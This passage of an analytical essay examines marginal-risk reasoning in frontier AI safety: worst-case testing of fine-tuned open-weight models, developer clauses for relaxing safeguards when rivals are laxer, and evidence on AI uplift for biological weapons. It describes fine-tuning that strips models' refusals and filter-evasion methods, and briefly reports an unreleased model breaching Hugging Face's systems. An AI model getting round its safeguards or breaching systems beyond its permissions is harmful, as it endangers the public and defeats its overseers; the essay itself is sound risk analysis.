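A company that runs a model on its own servers can test the model as customers will use it, with its filters in place. This test is not very informative for an open-weight model, because users can change the model after downloading it. The developer has to estimate what the model could do after a capable attacker has modified it.

OpenAI's 2025 study is the best-known attempt. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, used OpenAI's own training methods to make the strongest versions they could, and then tested those versions.

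OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. "High" is the level of ability at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which uses a post-AI baseline. The first question also needs a comparison for biology, because "High" there means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift".

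In biology, the extra training helped a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing. The modified model scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on a test of practical know-how, and lower than o3 on all the other tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, and it beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. When Wallace and colleagues compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with the other open models, they found that on most tests at least one of them already scored about as well.

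The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. No version matched o3, and every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any of these areas, and the company published the weights.

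The study's errors affect its two questions differently. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated those models. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so the company's answer to the second question is cautious. But their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, and the answer to the first question may understate the danger. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

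By April 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, had passed o3 in general ability, by 151.6 to 147.3. The conclusion that open models as a group stay below o3 therefore no longer holds, at least for general ability. The gpt-oss weights have not changed since August 2025, but their marginal risk compared with what anyone can download has probably shrunk to almost nothing.

Later work has mostly been guidance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats worst-case tests on modified models as a necessary step before an open release. The framework comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in where the limits are set. It recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one, because the developer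 can't control who uses it. Under the framework, the same model can be above or below the limit depending on how well society can absorb the harm at the time of release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai opened wider access through its servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer some time to change its mind.

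The framework also asks for the most thorough testing when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and for much lighter checks when it is well below them. Under this rule, a model of fixed ability will need lighter checks each year as the closed models improve, which is the problem Alaga and Chen describe. Tse and colleagues do ask developers to review from time to time whether the accumulated increase in risk calls for a different limit.

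The government tests do not fill the gap either, because CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with their safeguards removed, and AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability. Their results for the leading open models of 2026 are therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what the models can do than to a worst case.

### Available does not mean used

Even if a developer shows that an open-weight model equals its own in every test, it hasn't shown that its own model adds no risk, because the people it worries about may not be using the open-weight model.

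To use an available model, people have to know that it exists and that it is good at what they want, and they have to be able to run it. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. CAISI ran a slightly compressed version of GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Tse and colleagues think that the need for so much computing power concentrates the risk from the most capable open models among well-resourced groups.

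Skill also matters. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups. Ordinary users run models as they are, skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully. The best-resourced groups have skills, data and money comparable to the original developer's.

These barriers are weaker than they look, because one capable team can do the difficult work and publish the result for others to use. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Hardware is also only a temporary obstacle. According to an August 2025 finding on Epoch's list, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best closed models within a year or less.

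Open models are often cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was weaker on those attacks, so its lower price does not buy the same result.

The ransomware example, with its 100 attempts a year, shows how much use matters. Each attempt has a 0.0025 chance of success without AI help and a 0.005 chance with it. Suppose an open-weight model can give this help, but only 20 of the 100 attempts use it. The expected number of successes is then 0.3 a year. Now a company releases an equally capable model that is much easier to use, and 80 of the attempts use one model or the other. Expected successes rise to 0.45 a year. The new model's marginal risk is therefore 0.15 expected successes a year, though a comparison of test scores would have put it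 at zero.

Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, though they acknowledge that other qualities, such as how easy a model is to run, could matter too. It would help to know how many attackers use each model, but hardly anyone does. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from one website. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer has no reliable way to see what they do with it.

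## Rules that let a developer relax safeguards when rivals are laxer

A developer can argue that its own safeguards matter less when a rival's are weak. Several companies have written this argument into their safety frameworks, published policies that list the dangerous abilities they watch for and the protections each one requires. GovAI counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

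Suppose a developer's framework requires a strict filter on any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival then releases a model, and the developer examines it and confirms that the model is as capable as its own but has a weaker filter. The developer reasons that anyone its filter blocks can use the rival's model instead, so loosening the filter would add little to the total risk. It then lowers its requirement.

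The developer has responded to a more dangerous world by protecting its model less, though the model has not changed. That can be reasonable if the safeguard no longer makes a difference, so most of the dispute is about whether a developer can know this.

### What the companies have written

The clauses differ in what a rival's model can change and in what the company must do first.

| Framework | What a laxer rival can change | What the company must do or show |
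|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Confirm the facts, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended security level | Find that its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
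| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as "critical" | Find that the harm could occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The estimate of what the model adds | Compare it with available tools, including open-weight models |

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to GovAI, such as when a clearly bad actor was racing towards imminent catastrophe and AI itself would help in the defence. Even then, the company would act only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version replaced the emergency with a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic kept this wording in May 2025.

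Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.2, from April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's notes on the policy changes, which run to version 3.3 in May 2026, don't mention the clause on rivals, so they don't show whether the rewrite kept it.

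OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival has a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. "Critical" is the higher level, for abilities that could open up an entirely new route to severe harm. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has such a model, whereas Anthropic's 2025 clause also covered a rival that was only about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival.

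OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It looks at the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those models are protected. OpenAI commits to announcing a change only under the separate clause on relaxing safeguards. A lax rival might therefore influence an ordinary decision without any announcement, although the framework leaves open whether a higher baseline should make the group more lenient or more careful.

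OpenAI has said that it will revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced changes to monitoring, alignment and the security of research systems. One of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and its forthcoming model Astra showed signs of reaching the Critical level in hacking. The announcement contains no new text for the clause on rivals.

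The revision appears to be late by OpenAI's own standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra Critical in hacking on 1 September 2026, and it still linked to the framework of April 2025. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" for its new training practices. The nine latest items on OpenAI's *Safety* page, which run to 9 November, don't include a new version. The 2025 clause therefore still seems to be in force.

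OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework defines the middle tier of biological and chemical risk by comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can't move a model out of that tier, because the 2021 baseline is fixed.

GovAI found no provision for relaxing safeguards when rivals are laxer in Google DeepMind's first framework. In February 2025, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September 2025. The remaining language mostly concerns security, meaning the protection of a model's weights against theft. DeepMind may lower the recommended security level if public models with similar abilities have weaker protection. It still warned that some safeguards have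 much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison with other models into its threshold. A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that would be enough for the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that the attack could happen without its model, so neither model is critical under this test. If one company withdrew its model, the other's would immediately become critical. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

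### The case for the clause

Safeguards take staff time and computing power, and they can hinder legitimate users. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some ordinary biologists. If every attacker can switch without difficulty to an equally good model that has no such filter, the filter still has these drawbacks but prevents no harm. GovAI criticizes the clauses but accepts that this reasoning is intuitively sensible.

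The argument for relaxing safeguards when rivals are laxer is most convincing for protection against the theft of weights. If a company's model is no better than one that anybody can download, a thief gains little by stealing it, so expensive protection against spies adds little safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept this comparison with open models for security. According to GovAI, it is less clear whether the code allows the comparison for safety measures such as filters.

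A different argument is that one company's restraint may let a less careful company take the lead. If the careful developer releases later and refuses more requests, some of its customers will leave, and more of the world's AI use may end up on the less protected model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards. They argued that without such standards, more cautious companies suffer a "competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

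The second argument is about what the developer loses by keeping a safeguard, so it would apply even where the safeguard still works. OpenAI's clause rules this argument out, because the company may lower a safeguard only if the overall risk stays about the same, however much business it loses by keeping the safeguard. Anthropic's 2023 emergency provision came closer to the argument, since it dealt with a careless actor pulling ahead.

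Caution can also benefit a developer. GovAI points out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, that early movers may gain influence over later regulation, and that a good record protects a company after an accident. Whether these benefits outweigh the losses from a delay probably varies by case, and neither side offers figures.

### What a developer would have to verify

GovAI divides the judgement into three steps. The developer has to establish that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

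Developers find it difficult to tell whether even their own models have passed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It would have less access to a rival's model and might have to rely on published scores, which can be inflated or come from tests that it can't reproduce. A developer that overestimates a rival's model will loosen its own safeguards for no good reason.

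OpenAI has since proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports three problems with this measure, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

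The second step requires knowledge that rivals have reasons to keep secret. A company may not describe its monitoring, and an outsider who queries the model can't see who would have received a warning. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different methods. According to GovAI, developers seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. But a rival that neglects safety may be the least likely to take part.

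In late 2026, OpenAI cited its pause in training its most capable models as an example of a choice made without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom. That pause concerned training, while the clause on rivals mainly concerns safeguards for released models, which are easier to observe from outside. Still, the clause calls for rigorous confirmation, and OpenAI's account suggests it is far from being able to provide that.

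For the third step, a developer needs to decide how much extra risk is "meaningful" (OpenAI's word) or "small" (Anthropic's word in 2025). GovAI found no framework that explains how the company carries out these steps.

If a developer is 80% likely to be right at each of the three steps, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The mistakes probably aren't independent, though. A company under pressure to release has a motive to overrate its rival's model, underrate its rival's safeguards and call the remaining difference small, so its errors would tend to favor relaxing its own safeguards.

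### When matching a rival adds risk

According to GovAI, even with perfect information, lowering a safeguard leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's risky model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, and warns that there may be others.

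The first two can fail because attackers may not know of a model or be able to run it, which also keeps some of them from using open-weight models. If a famous model has a strong filter and an obscure one has none, loosening the famous model's filter helps people who would never have found the obscure one.

The third condition is easy to miss because comparing two models' overall ability doesn't test it. In the ransomware example, criminals made 100 attempts a year, with chances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.5 at the four steps, and succeeded 0.25 times a year. Suppose the rival's unguarded model doubles the chance of breaking in, while the developer's model, without safeguards, would double only the chance of reaching the backups. Either model alone would raise successes to 0.5 a year, but criminals who can use both will succeed 1.0 times a year (100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5). A developer that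 compared the models only separately might conclude that removing its safeguards would change nothing.

All three conditions concern misuse. With accidents, as with the careless virus laboratories, each source of harm adds to the total. GovAI's examples are models that give bad health advice or worsen a user's mental illness. A second company that drops its protections against these harms puts its own users at risk, even if another company's users were already exposed. The same applies to models that might escape human control.

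OpenAI's clause covers every category the company tracks, including AI self-improvement as well as biology, chemistry and hacking, without making this distinction. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully would probably rule out most uses of the clause for self-improvement, but only if the company noticed that the reasoning about attackers switching to a rival's model doesn't apply there.

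### Sudden and gradual decline

According to the "race to the bottom" argument, if every company may lower its safeguards to match a laxer rival's, the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. When one company drops a safeguard, its competitors fear losing ground and lower theirs, so safeguards can weaken quickly across the industry. GovAI considers this plausible in such a competitive market unless a government steps in.

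OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60%. The promise would let OpenAI drop to 61%, where it would let through 39% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. OpenAI could never undercut the rival or start the decline, but it could follow the rival down. If the rival then dropped to 30%, OpenAI's lower limit would fall too, so that limit depends on a company that made no promise. The main protection in this case is the other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully.

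OpenAI's clause also doesn't require the company to raise its safeguards again if the rival repairs its filter or withdraws its model, even though the reason for lowering them would be gone. A developer whose safety argument assumes that a rival is lax should reconsider its decision when that assumption fails. If the rival's model has open weights, its release can't be undone, so the developer would only need to check whether attackers still use it.

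Standards can also erode without any company behaving badly. Suppose ten developers each loosen a safeguard in the same month, and each change raises the total risk by 1%. Together the changes raise it by about 10.5%, because each increase builds on the one before. If the developers did the same every month for a year, the total risk would more than triple (1.01^120 ≈ 3.3).

A limit on each developer's contribution doesn't stop this, as Alaga and Chen's example of repeated 5% increases showed. Developers could instead agree on a shared limit. Ten developers sharing a 5% limit could each add 0.5%, but someone would have to assign the shares and check that developers kept to them.

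GovAI reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned in June 2025 that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices. It remains unclear what the common practice would be.

### Whether to abandon marginal risk

Some critics go further and want to drop marginal risk altogether. *Marginal risk is BS*, the forum post that describes the careless virus laboratories, argues that a developer should ask only whether the total risk is acceptable, and that its competitors' behavior is no excuse.

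The first, practical reply is that nobody has enough data to estimate the absolute probability of severe attacks well, because such attacks are rare and depend on circumstances. GovAI notes that a comparison can still be informative when both absolute figures are uncertain, as in an uplift experiment. If developers stopped using marginal risk, they would lose the kind of evidence they can most easily collect.

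A further reply is that an absolute limit can require a developer to withdraw a model even when this prevents no attacks. In the ransomware example, after an equal open-weight model appeared, there were 2.0 successful attacks a year with or without the first developer's model. If the developer had an absolute limit of 1.0, it would have to withdraw its model, and criminals would succeed just as often. It might also have to withhold a model that mainly helped defenders, because the total would still be above 1.0 even after the model reduced it.

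The critic can reasonably reply that if every developer had kept to the absolute limit, nobody would have released the open-weight model, and the total would never have reached 2.0. An absolute limit works when most developers follow it, while a marginal comparison measures what one developer's choice changes if the others carry on. Which one a company should use therefore depends on whether its restraint influences anyone else. A large developer whose policies others copy, or whose refusal might prompt a government to act, has more reason to hold to an absolute limit than a small one that nobody watches.

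Meta's test for a critical model resembles the defence, rejected by some courts, that the harm would have happened anyway. GovAI describes a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his illness. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but some legal systems hold all the owners liable. GovAI also thinks that a company may face greater liability if it recognised a risk and protected against it, then weakened the protection because a competitor had none, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

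Marginal reasoning has worked better in biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the risk from one more relatively low, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general but objects to using competitors' models as the baseline without much more analysis and public debate.

The most defensible rule seems to be one that requires developers to publish both marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic's 2025 clause partly met this standard by committing the company to acknowledge the overall risk if it lowered its safeguards, but it did not require the company to reduce that risk.

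### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards because a rival's were weaker. OpenAI would have to acknowledge such a change publicly, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it hasn't made one. It is much weaker evidence for Meta or Microsoft, which compare a model with others as part of their initial assessment. A model that falls below the threshold because of that comparison never receives the stricter safeguards, so there is no reduction to announce.

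OpenAI came close to using the clause when it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, since it compared the model with existing open-weight ones. But it had also judged the model to be below the High level, so it didn't need the clause.

In 2026 the best-known decisions were to slow training rather than relax safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its training to improve security, even though this hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same. But both acted on worries about their own models, and clauses that let a developer relax safeguards matter most when a company thinks its own model is fine and a competitor is gaining on it, so these decisions don't show that the clauses are harmless.

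## Laboratory skill as a barrier to biological weapons

A developer can also argue that its model adds little risk without mentioning its rivals. In biology the usual argument relies on the wet-lab bottleneck. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want a biological weapon can already find most of the written information they need.
2. What they lack is hands-on laboratory skill.
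3. That skill spreads slowly, mostly from one person to another.
4. A language model gives its users information but not skill.
5. Therefore a language model adds little to the risk.

The premises about information, missing skill and slow spread all describe the world outside the model. The conclusion also depends on a premise about what a language model gives its users, which is easy to leave out because it sounds obvious. Whether that premise holds depends on the skill as well as the model, since some skills are easier to teach in words than others. The argument also assumes that attackers can't pay for the skill they lack, for example by hiring a contract laboratory.

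### What past weapons programmes suggest

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Much of the evidence that it matters for biological weapons comes from the history of programmes that tried to make them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that these programmes' success depended on how they organised and managed the work and on the scientists' social environment. The same factors constrained large programmes and small ones, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made the work harder by keeping scientists from sharing knowledge freely.

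Her 2014 book on the subject also covers the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes. According to the description in SAU Tech's online bookstore, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and found that programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much they spent. One reason is that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, a review of the book, Adalja (2015) recalls that audiences often asked him why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if the work was so easy. He had never been satisfied with his own answer, and he found hers convincing.

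This is good evidence that written information was not enough in the twentieth century, when all five programmes ran. It is weaker evidence about a person with a capable AI model. Some of the obstacles were bad management and poor teamwork, which a model may do little to fix. But secrecy hurt these programmes partly because their scientists couldn't ask outsiders for help, and a secret programme today could consult a model without safeguards instead of recruiting anyone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier. According to George Mason University's (2024) introduction to a podcast with her, her reason is that new tools create problems that take new kinds of expertise to solve.

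Critics reply that models can already pass on some of this know-how. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Brent and McKelvey reported in 2025 that the models of the time could guide users through a demanding laboratory task with a live virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

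The two sides may partly mean different things by tacit knowledge. Some of it is experience that specialists never wrote down in one place, such as the usual causes of a failed experiment, and a model can put that into words. Some of it is manual and visual skill, which text conveys badly. A written troubleshooting test measures only the part that people can put into words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also notes that none of the work it reviews, including Brent and McKelvey's, demonstrates the whole route to a weapon.

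Nobody knows exactly how many people have the necessary laboratory skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate by Esvelt that only about 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic procedures for assembling a virus. Laboratory skill is not a barrier for those people, so a safety argument has to rely on something else, such as their intentions.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument in a laboratory with 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

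The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. Everyone took a safety course and a four-hour lesson in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure of success, which the team had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

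Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The ratio between the two success rates had a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

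The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more out of the data. The model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Because the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the registered one.

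Applying the factor of 1.42 separately to each step of an attack would also be a mistake. Over three steps that would give 2.9 (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42), but the team's estimate for completing the three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Other results suggest that AI helped people get further in the work but not finish it. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in its tool, while more of the internet group came to believe that AI would have helped them.

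The premise that skill spreads slowly from person to person also looks wrong for keeping cells alive. People have traditionally learned this by working beside a mentor, but more than half of the novices in the internet group taught themselves in eight weeks with no mentor and no AI. The premise held up better for the whole sequence, which only nine people across both groups completed.

The trial left out parts of the work that would stop many real attackers. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a novice would succeed outside the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

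Other published laboratory trials have been much smaller. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as pilots with ten people or fewer, or trials of short tasks only. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from a different team, reports another small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

### Why the result belongs to 2025

The trial tested models available during one summer. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The AI group struggled most with tasks that required the models to analyse genetic sequences, because the models often made mistakes. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since reduced such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case.

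The participants also used AI mainly by typing questions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes newer systems that connect AI to smart glasses and robots and assist people while they work. If YouTube helped novices most because it let them watch someone do the task, a system that watches novices work and corrects their mistakes might help more than text did, but the trial provides no estimate of how much more.

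The trial might also have had different results with people other than paid beginners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that finds the laboratory evidence mixed, the size of the benefit may depend on what the user already knows, and experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The trial can't test this because it excluded anyone with much relevant training. Future beginners may also be better at getting useful answers from AI, since more of them will have grown up with it.

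The comparison group's success rate can also change over time. Suppose better teaching videos raised the internet group's success at growing cells from 55% to 65%, and the AI group's from 69% to 70%. The ratio between them would fall from 1.25 to 1.08, and AI would seem to matter less, although more novices would succeed in both groups. A developer that repeats the trial should therefore report both success rates as well as the ratio.

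### How developers use the premise

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on assumptions about how hard biological work is, but they don't always state them.

| Where the assumption appears | What it takes to be true | Open or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Scarce human expertise is the main barrier | Open |
| Anthropic's threshold for known weapons | People with basic technical training need significant help | Implied |
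| Anthropic's choice of safeguards in February 2026 | Non-experts need guidance over weeks or months | Open |
| OpenAI's "High" level in biology | Novices fall short with the tools they already have | Implied |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute" for the specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic calls this scarce expertise "currently the primary barrier", which implies that the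 barrier could disappear.

Anthropic used to apply its novel-weapons threshold to models that could "significantly help" an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, saying that the new version better tracked the threat that worried it. In its August Risk Report, the company said that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to acknowledge that uplift and still place the models below the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers AI replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

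For known weapons, Anthropic no longer relies on novices' lack of laboratory skill to keep them from benefiting from its strongest models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, notes that the company already treats several of these models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's case for releasing them depends on their safeguards, but the design of those safeguards still takes the difficulty of laboratory work into account.

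Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the company worried most about methods of evading its filters that work reliably for a long time. If laboratory work became easier, one good conversation might be enough, and brief lapses in the filters would matter more. Anthropic said it had less confidence in its safeguards in that case. The blogger thezvi thinks one conversation could plausibly be enough already, since an attacker might be stuck on a single problem. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted.

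The February report also describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. That is 2.53 times as much, just below the 2.8 at which Anthropic had said it would require stronger safeguards. Every plan contained critical errors. The improvement was larger in written planning (2.53 times) than in the laboratory (about 1.4 times), as the wet-lab argument predicts, but the tasks and scoring were too different for a close comparison. Anthropic says that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, which is one reason it remains uncertain how much its models would help in practice.

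Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* found in July 2025 that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers with a human uplift trial, and that OpenAI had none. OpenAI's definition of "High" compares novices with and without a model, but it doesn't specify what stops the novices who lack one. The company's tests of gpt-oss relied on written questions. These are becoming weaker evidence because AI systems have approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

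According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report still cited the 1.42 figure a year after the trial. He objects that a ratio misses the main concern. He worries less about a modest speed-up than about success by people who previously had no realistic chance.

The same report estimates the risk of novel weapons. According to thezvi's summary, each well-resourced group has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used within a decade. For ten such groups, these figures multiply to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, the range thezvi reports. Scarce expertise affects the chance of success, and thezvi asks whether that chance shouldn't depend on how much AI helps. If AI raised it from 10% to 20%, the top of the range would double to 1 in 25.

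Anthropic has also changed its February assessment of biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low". It did so because it discovered that its safeguards had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months, not because the difficulty of laboratory work had changed. To track changes in that difficulty, the February report lists several things to watch, including how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the route to a weapon is. Anthropic promised to consider any "significant" change in these, but gave no figure for what counts as significant.

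## Cloud laboratories, benchtop DNA synthesizers and contract research

The argument from laboratory skill rests on the assumption that a would-be attacker who lacks the skill can't pay for it. Three kinds of business give reason to check that assumption. Cloud laboratories run customers' experiments with robots, contract research firms run them with people, and makers of benchtop synthesizers sell machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. If an attacker could hire a cloud laboratory or a contract firm, his own lack of skill would matter less, and the provider's willingness to take the job would matter more. A benchtop machine supplies little skill, but it can remove a check that DNA firms now carry out.

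### What a cloud laboratory does

A cloud laboratory is a highly automated laboratory that customers run over the internet. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, describe how customers use one. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information, then uses the provider's software to specify each step of an experiment. Some customers send in their own samples, and others use materials the provider keeps in stock. Robots carry out the steps while the customer watches the data come in and can often make adjustments. The customer then downloads the results, and the provider sometimes ships back a physical product.

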